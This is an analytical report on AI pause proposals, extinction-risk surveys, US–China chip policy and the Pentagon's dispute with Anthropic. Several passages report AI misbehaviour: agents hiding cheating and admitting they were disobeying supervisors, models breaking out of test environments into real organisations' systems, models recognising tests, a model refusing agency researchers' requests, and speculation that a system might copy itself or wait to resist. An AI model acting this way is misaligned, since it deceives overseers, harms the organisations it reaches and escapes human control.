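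MIRI proposes limits that inspectors can check. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Governments would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group with an unregistered cluster could not easily exceed the limit.

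The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI includes research because a better training method can achieve with few chips what once required many. Controlling research is the most intrusive part of the plan, since a government would have to restrict what scientists study and publish.

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, would go further than most advocates to enforce an agreement to stop development. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that states might have to destroy a data centre in a country that refused to stop. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, and that advances in AI could weaken it later.

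### The argument for stopping

The different proposals share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers have no method that assures human control of an AI system much more capable than people.
2. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it.
3. Nobody can reliably say in advance which model will be the first to pose that danger.
4. Governments should therefore stop the whole line of development and not approve or reject models one at a time.

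There is good evidence that control fails in today's systems. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the July attack and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office also cites three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations from test environments, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company. Human error contributed at Meta, where someone had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access, but control is not assured if it depends on nobody making such a mistake.

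From there, advocates have to extrapolate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train a model until its behaviour looks right, rather than designing its goals line by line, and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. They argue that any mismatch with the goals developers intended becomes more dangerous as the model grows more capable. This plausibly explains why the problem is hard, but nobody has shown that it cannot be solved in time. Amodei concludes from many of the same failures that an extra year or two of research could make a decisive difference.

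The claim that losing control of AI would be irreversible rests almost entirely on judgement, because there is no precedent to test it against. People have contained every incident so far. Those who want development stopped reply that this is to be expected while the systems are weaker than their overseers, and that a more capable system could copy itself to other computers or wait to act openly until resistance was useless. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here might leave nobody to learn from it. The dispute is therefore partly about how much to risk on an untested argument.

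Evidence for the third claim has grown stronger. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model sometimes produced text stating that it was probably being tested. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This supports Westover and Sheffield's objection to approving models one by one.

Their objection also applies to the Sanders and Casar bill. After the pause, the new department would examine plans and approve models one at a time, using the same unreliable tests. The permanent ban has the same problem, because officials would have to recognise a superintelligence before they could prohibit it. MIRI's limits on computing power avoid this, but they would also stop many models that would have been harmless. Anyone who fully accepts the third claim should therefore prefer MIRI's approach.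 The bill makes more sense to someone who thinks that testing is poor now but could improve during a pause.

### Expert estimates of extinction risk

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey on the question, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and varied the rest of the wording. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated the risk. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive.

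| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022, AI specialists | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
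| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022, superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The answers in the 2023 survey are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different respondents answered the different versions of the question, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap still shows how much the wording matters and how unsure people are of their estimates. Most people who received the survey did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

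The surveys still support the limited conclusion that many people who build AI think the chance of a permanent catastrophe is higher than any regulator would tolerate in a bridge or a medicine. They cannot settle whether to halt development, because that depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk. A halt that cut the risk from 10% to 2% would be worth a great deal, but a halt that only moved the work to a less careful country might make things worse. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure that covers more than extinction, and he still rejects a pause.

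### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

A halt would delay any good the next models might do. If those models would have helped cure diseases, some people would die who could have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that people alive today could reasonably accept a considerable risk from superintelligence, because they will otherwise die of age or disease. But he also saw a case for slowing down or pausing briefly just before the most dangerous step.

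Casar answers that his bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about "medical breakthroughs". Some specialised systems support his point, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has become a standard tool in biology. It needed far less computing power than the bill's threshold. But his reply is only partial, because the companies expect much of the scientific work in future to be done by general-purpose models, which a halt would stop. Advocates of a halt have to accept that some cures may come later, and argue that this is better than an irreversible disaster. That argument is strong if the halt lasts two years, but weaker if it lasts thirty.

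The Sanders and Casar bill has a harder time addressing foreign development, because an American law cannot stop a laboratory in China. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would start without waiting for either. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry object to this. He replied that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments that reflect its own tolerance for risk, Roll Call reported. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address what China would do in the meantime.

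Some campaigners who fear superintelligence still hesitate to back Sanders and Casar. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. MIRI would also include China from the start. Its proposal relies on the difficulty of hiding the thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity needed to train a frontier model. If better methods reduce those needs, secret projects will become easier.

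Some advocates add that it does not matter who builds an uncontrollable superintelligence first, since everyone would lose. The argument works only if nobody could control it. A leader who thinks a careful American company would probably control it, and a careless foreign one would probably fail, still has a reason to keep going, despite the surveys and incidents.

### A sudden jump after the halt

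A halt could also make the restart more dangerous. While companies are forbidden to train larger models, manufacturers may keep making chips and researchers may find methods that need fewer of them. When the halt ends, or someone breaks it, a developer could use all these gains at once.

Suppose that each year the number of available chips doubles and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After a three-year halt, a company would have 8 times as many chips and get 8 times as much from each, so its first new model could use 64 times the effective computing power. Without a halt, developers would have reached that level in smaller steps and could have studied a model at each one. The halt would deprive safety researchers of those models and give society less time to adapt.

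The example probably exaggerates the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still need chips to run existing models. A halt would also prevent many of the large experiments researchers need to find out which new methods work at scale. The extra time would help too, if safety researchers used it well.

How much of the danger remains depends on what governments stop. The Sanders and Casar bill would let chip production continue, along with research below 10²⁵ operations. But the department would have to adjust that threshold every year and could lower it as methods improve. It could also refuse a charter to any company that tried to make the whole jump in capability in one training run. MIRI's plan would do more to keep the potential for such a jump from growing, because it would restrict research and control chips from the outset.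 The plan would then have to last until scientists solved the control problem, since a government that abandoned it early would still have more chips and better ideas available than when it began.

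## Why do other leaders want to keep racing?

Donald Trump rejects both a halt and the slower pace that several company heads endorsed in September 2026. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said the government could "put guardrails" on the technology, but Stanciuc reports that he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that would never come about. In a phone call on 14 September to a Los Angeles conference where Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on stage, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. According to Garekar, he wrote online that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

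David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote on 13 September that if a company finds its unreleased models frightening, it should slow down and "stop pretending" that it needs anyone else's permission. He suspected Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, and added that AI companies had a selfish reason to be careful because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

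Mark Zuckerberg also wants each company to decide for itself, but he talks less about China. In a July 2025 letter, he promised to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Two months later, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late was a bigger risk for Meta. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most sweeping case. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, which it likens to murder.

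Trump wants a national victory, Zuckerberg wants his company to arrive in time, and Andreessen thinks progress itself saves lives. Huang shares Trump's aim of beating China but wants to do it partly by selling to China, which many other advocates of speed consider self-defeating.

### The gap with China

The argument that China will overtake anyone who slows down depends on how far behind China is. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. It used ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's ratings work like those in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher, its expected share of the votes is

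1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At ratings near 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI combined many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning into one index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each level an American model had reached. Its January 2026 analysis put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 cited a gap of about four to eight months between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. That gap is only indirect evidence about China, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models.

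Stanford's figure looks much smaller mainly because Arena's voters often ask everyday questions that both models answer well. Epoch's index includes harder problems, on which a better model can show a larger advantage. All these comparisons cover models that outsiders could use, so they may understate the American lead when a company withholds its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They also predate the acceleration that Amodei reported over the summer. Seven months is a reasonable working figure, but not a precise measure of how long the United States can wait.

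The table uses the shortest, average and longest gaps in Epoch's analysis to show how much of the American lead would remain if every American developer stopped and Chinese developers carried on as before.

| American delay | From a 4-month lead | From a 7-month lead | From a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.6 months ahead | 5.6 months ahead | 12.6 months ahead |
| Six months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 8 months ahead |

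A six-week pause would use up about a fifth of an average lead. Trump's objection would be serious if the pause lasted six months, because that would use up nearly all of the lead.

Anthropic's actual delay sets the country back less than the table suggests, because it postpones one stage of training at one company while OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep working. A legally required waiting period would set the country back more, because it would recur. A company that trained two generations a year and waited 90 days after each would spend about six months of every year waiting.

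Chinese developers would probably also slow down somewhat if American ones did, because they learn from American models. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, describes how Chinese laboratories send an American model huge numbers of questions and train their own systems on the answers, a practice called distillation. Distillation helps a laboratory catch up much more than it helps it get ahead, and once it had caught up, it would have to rely on its own research and chips.

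Feith, formerly the National Security Council's senior director for technology, expects chips to decide the race. He cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If China can stay within seven months of the United States despite that shortage, its researchers are either using their chips very well or getting many more from elsewhere. Either explanation would make the American lead less secure, but wouldn't show that China would overtake the United States during a short delay.

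The case for racing is stronger if AI is now speeding up AI research. A seven-month lead would then mean a larger gap in capability each year, and the country that lost it might never regain it. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend, because it also leaves less time for safety checks.

### Stronger models as a defence

Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful for defence, including against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The Mythos models gave this argument some support in 2026, because Anthropic's selected partners could look for security flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

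This works only if the defenders get the model early enough. If they needed three months to repair the flaws a new model finds, and a hostile state had an equally good model seven months after the American one appeared, they would finish four months before the hostile model arrived. A six-week American delay would still leave them more than two months, but after a six-month delay the hostile model would arrive two months before they finished. An advocate of speed can fairly use this example against a long unilateral halt.

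The same example is a reason not to release the strongest models to everyone at once, since attackers would start using them on the same day as defenders. Huang nevertheless wants open models to be widely available. In his opening remarks to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he said that they help researchers examine AI and make it safer. Open models do help research, but developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

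A lead over China is also little help when the danger comes from the defender's own model, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because a software company can release a fix within hours of writing it, while a new vaccine needs factories, trials and people willing to take it.

### The price of delay

Andreessen is right that delay can lead to preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If future AI prevented just 1% of those deaths, and a six-week pause in development delayed that benefit by six weeks, about 69,000 more people would die.

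The economic cost of delay could also be large. If AI raises American growth by one percentage point a year, delaying that boost by six weeks would leave annual output about 0.12% lower, or roughly $35 billion in a $30 trillion economy. A six-month delay would cost about $150 billion a year.

These figures probably overstate the loss. Many companies have yet to make good use of the models they have. A promising drug also has to pass years of clinical trials, so getting a better model six weeks late would not necessarily delay the drug by six weeks.

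More importantly, people who want to slow down also claim to be saving lives. There are about 8 billion people, so a delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by only one in 100,000 would save about 80,000 lives on average, more than the 69,000 in the example. Someone who accepts the 5% median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers could easily believe that six weeks of good safety work would do that much, as long as the delay didn't let a more reckless developer take the lead. When Andreessen makes his accusation of murder, he assumes that the benefits of speed are certain and leaves out the deaths that speed might cause.

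### Whether the dangers are real

In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no evolved drive to survive or dominate. Huang also thinks other industry leaders overstate the risks. They are right that nobody has shown that today's systems have such a drive, and right to distrust confident predictions of when a catastrophe will happen.

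But an AI system can harm people without hating them. It made no difference to Hugging Face whether OpenAI's agents "wanted" anything in the human sense. Another difficulty with Trump's position is that a technology powerful enough to decide which country leads the world could also cause great damage if it malfunctions or if criminals steal it. His own administration took one such danger seriously in June, when it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models over a flaw in their safeguards.

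Trump and Sacks both question the company heads' motives, but their explanations conflict. Sacks suspects the companies want rules that would protect them from newer competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might protect Anthropic or bankrupt it, but they could hardly do both. Even if a company would profit from a rule, it may still be right about the danger.

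Sacks's point about liability is more useful, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring a new agency. However, a court can award damages only after the harm, and a company can pay no more than it has. If a rogue swarm of agents caused the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears, the victims might recover only a fraction of their losses. The risk of bankruptcy is also unlikely to stop a developer who believes that a competitor will build the same system next month anyway.

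### Selling chips to China

Nvidia's case for selling to China rests on a different idea of winning. In *'I take full responsibility'*, the remarks he prepared for House members on 1 December, Huang says the United States benefits when other countries build their AI on American technology, because American models and services can then reach their markets and Washington has more say over who gets the best equipment. In Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he says cutting off American suppliers would give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow before it sells abroad. He fears a repeat of 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a world leader.

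Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang accepts that national security should limit chip sales and says American customers should get the most advanced chips first. He also stands to gain from sales to China. On an earnings call in 2025, he valued the country's AI market at $50 billion and complained that American companies were effectively shut out of it, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

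Supporters of his view have a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for that law regrets the result and opposes new chip controls. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

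Feith replies that Beijing wanted to be self-sufficient long before the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American restrictions pushing it to do so. He also argues that selling chips to China would help its companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both abroad, the outcome Huang says he wants to prevent.

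Huawei's rising shipments are consistent with Feith's low estimate of its output, because he counts computing power and the congressman counts chips. At the first-half rate, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips in a year. Feith's source puts its 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, so each B300 would have the computing power of roughly seven to 18 Huawei chips. The United States would produce the equivalent of 6.9 million B300s. Huawei is growing quickly, but from a very low base, and it is hard to believe it could soon supply China and the rest of the world. The satellite makers of 1998 had an easier task, since nobody was denying them the machines needed to build a competing product.

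The extent of China's chip shortage is harder to establish. In May, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, Huang suggested that the American bans had failed to leave China short. But Feith says executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They have less reason to claim a shortage than Nvidia has to deny one, since admitting weakness doesn't obviously help their companies.

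### What has reached China

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump says he does not want China to have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300 and are one generation ahead of the H200.

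Between December and May the department approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese companies. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports the figure, which comes from records released by Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Approval did not mean that the chips were delivered. Feith told senators in June that no H200s had arrived by April, and Nvidia reported in August that Beijing was restricting purchases. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

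Beijing's reluctance weakens Huang's case. He expects sales to keep China dependent on American technology, but the Chinese government seems determined to avoid that dependence. Its reluctance also means the American licensing policy has had little chance to do the harm its critics feared.

Smugglers have probably supplied far more. Feith cites an estimate that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country, which implies a total of about 2 million. If all the approved chips had arrived, and each matched an H100, they would have increased that total by more than 40%.

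Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing any. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

Jensen Huang's conduct has made Nvidia's case harder to make. He resigned on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US officials are investigating over chip smuggling. Those officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. China denies this, and Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful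 blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. The smuggling is directly relevant to whether the government can trust companies to enforce limits on sales, though it doesn't show whether selling chips is good policy.

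### The defence bill

The committee's leaders want stricter controls for different reasons. Its Republican chair, Tim Scott, said that losing the AI race was "not an option". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home and keep chips from China's army (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Controls serve both aims because a longer lead over China would make a slowdown less risky and help the United States if it kept racing.

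Congress is close to putting the three chip bills that Amodei and OpenAI support into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House kept a similar measure out of it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this time Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed, shortly before the hearing with Huang. The table shows the provisions as they stood in early December.

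| Measure | Target | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Advanced chips | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
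| Match Act | Chipmaking machines | Seek matching controls from allies, then apply American controls to foreign suppliers; require US permission to service restricted machines |

The Blackwell ban would change less than it seems to, since Trump already opposes those sales. It would mainly stop him, or officials acting for him, from changing course during a trade negotiation. The Match Act may matter more in the long run. Chips wear out and become obsolete, but with the right machines China could make its own. But negotiators softened the act by dropping a complete ban on servicing machines that Chinese factories already have.

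An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became less convincing on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its own tracking software. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In early December both houses of Congress still had to pass the final bill, and Trump had to sign it.

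## How do defence and intelligence officials want to use powerful AI?

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI faster and to treat delay as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned models. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), he asked for the newest commercial models on military networks within 30 days of their public release. Company heads argue mainly about how fast to build AI, while Hegseth, as their customer, wants to be sure he can use what they build.

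### Military and intelligence uses

Hegseth's strategy set up seven projects. One is to build AI agents that help commanders at every stage from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another is to turn intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new weapons within hours instead of years. A third, GenAI.mil, gives Pentagon staff general-purpose models for everyday work.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

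AI models are useful to intelligence agencies, which collect far more recordings, images and messages than their staff can examine. A model can translate and summarise this material or search it for a name. It can also make plausible mistakes that an overworked analyst may miss.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other data to help staff find and choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion. Britain plans to have a similar "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors to weapons across its armed forces. People still approve strikes, but if software proposes targets faster than officers can check them, their approval may become a formality.

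American forces have used Claude in military operations. They relied on it during the war with Iran, even after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also reportedly used it in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Neither report establishes how much Claude contributed.

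### Limits on everyone else's access

A model that finds security flaws is most useful to a spy agency when its targets do not have one. The agency can use a flaw in a foreign network for years if nobody finds and repairs it, but a network owner with an equally good model may find it within days. Defenders also gain from getting such a model first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. So officials who want to break into networks and those who want to protect them can both favour restricting the strongest models, although they may disagree about whether to tell software companies about the flaws they find.

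Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 told the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. By May 2026 some officials also wanted the government to get new models before anyone else, though without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models went further.

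Defence and intelligence officials want tight limits on other people's use of AI and very few on their own. That is consistent if they trust the government more than anyone else, but it gives an AI company that has doubts about a particular government a reason to set its own limits.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks people without human involvement. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

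Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits, on unsupervised killing and domestic surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, a problem that better models could fix. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI made possible a kind of spying on Americans that existing law did not anticipate, and this objection would grow stronger as models improved.

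The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect. But a military may refuse to agree to give up an option it does not plan to use, particularly if a future war could change its plans.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national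 defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

These threats contradict each other, because one treated Anthropic's product as too dangerous to buy and the other treated it as too important to go without. Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

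### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

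Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after both announcements. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had grown more hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation.

Much of this did not hold up in court. Once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the government dropped its claim that the company had access to the system. The complaint about the operation was based on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

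Michael's one stronger point concerned emergencies. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. An officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier to respond. But Anthropic apparently offered the calls as a way to relax its limits, and the two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

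### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had applied two labels to it under separate laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California put one label on hold while the case continued. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

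The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | Title 10, section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks the label | The label is in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

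Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk, which concerns sabotage and similar subversion by an adversary. She found nothing in that law that allowed Hegseth to stop contractors doing unrelated business with the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

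In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers technology that somebody may "manipulate", even without a bad motive, so that it does not work as the government needs. Katsas thought manipulation was a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some requests, though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

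As Katsas pointed out, a contract can permit a use that the model has learned to refuse, and no one can be certain how a model will behave in a situation its developers never tested. If a model refused in combat, people could die.

The evidence that Claude would refuse was thin, however. The majority relied partly on a case in which Claude would not answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California record describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The majority's reasoning would also apply to almost any AI company, since they all train models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude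 was no riskier than other models of its kind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as requiring malice, like the older one. The majority's reading gives the government much more power. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now exclude an American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what officials want to do.

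On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

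Michael has not softened his position on Anthropic. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, he told CNBC that it was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that its terms barred weapons development. RedState's account of the Washington case, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allows. Michael also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

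Other parts of the government have been less strict. By April the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use Mythos. In May the White House was preparing guidance to help agencies get around the ban. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic against the Pentagon in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

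### What rival companies accepted

Hours after Trump's ban, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control. OpenAI would keep control of its technical safeguards, run the models only in the cloud, and involve its own security-cleared staff.

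The surveillance clause at first did little more than refer to existing law. After the public and his own staff criticised the deal, Altman said it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial suppliers. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

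He had a point about weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. If the Pentagon loosened the policy, OpenAI's limit would loosen too. The amended surveillance clause is firmer and close to what Anthropic wanted, which makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon could never accept such a limit. The Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's public resistance, or to letting a company decide what the limit meant.

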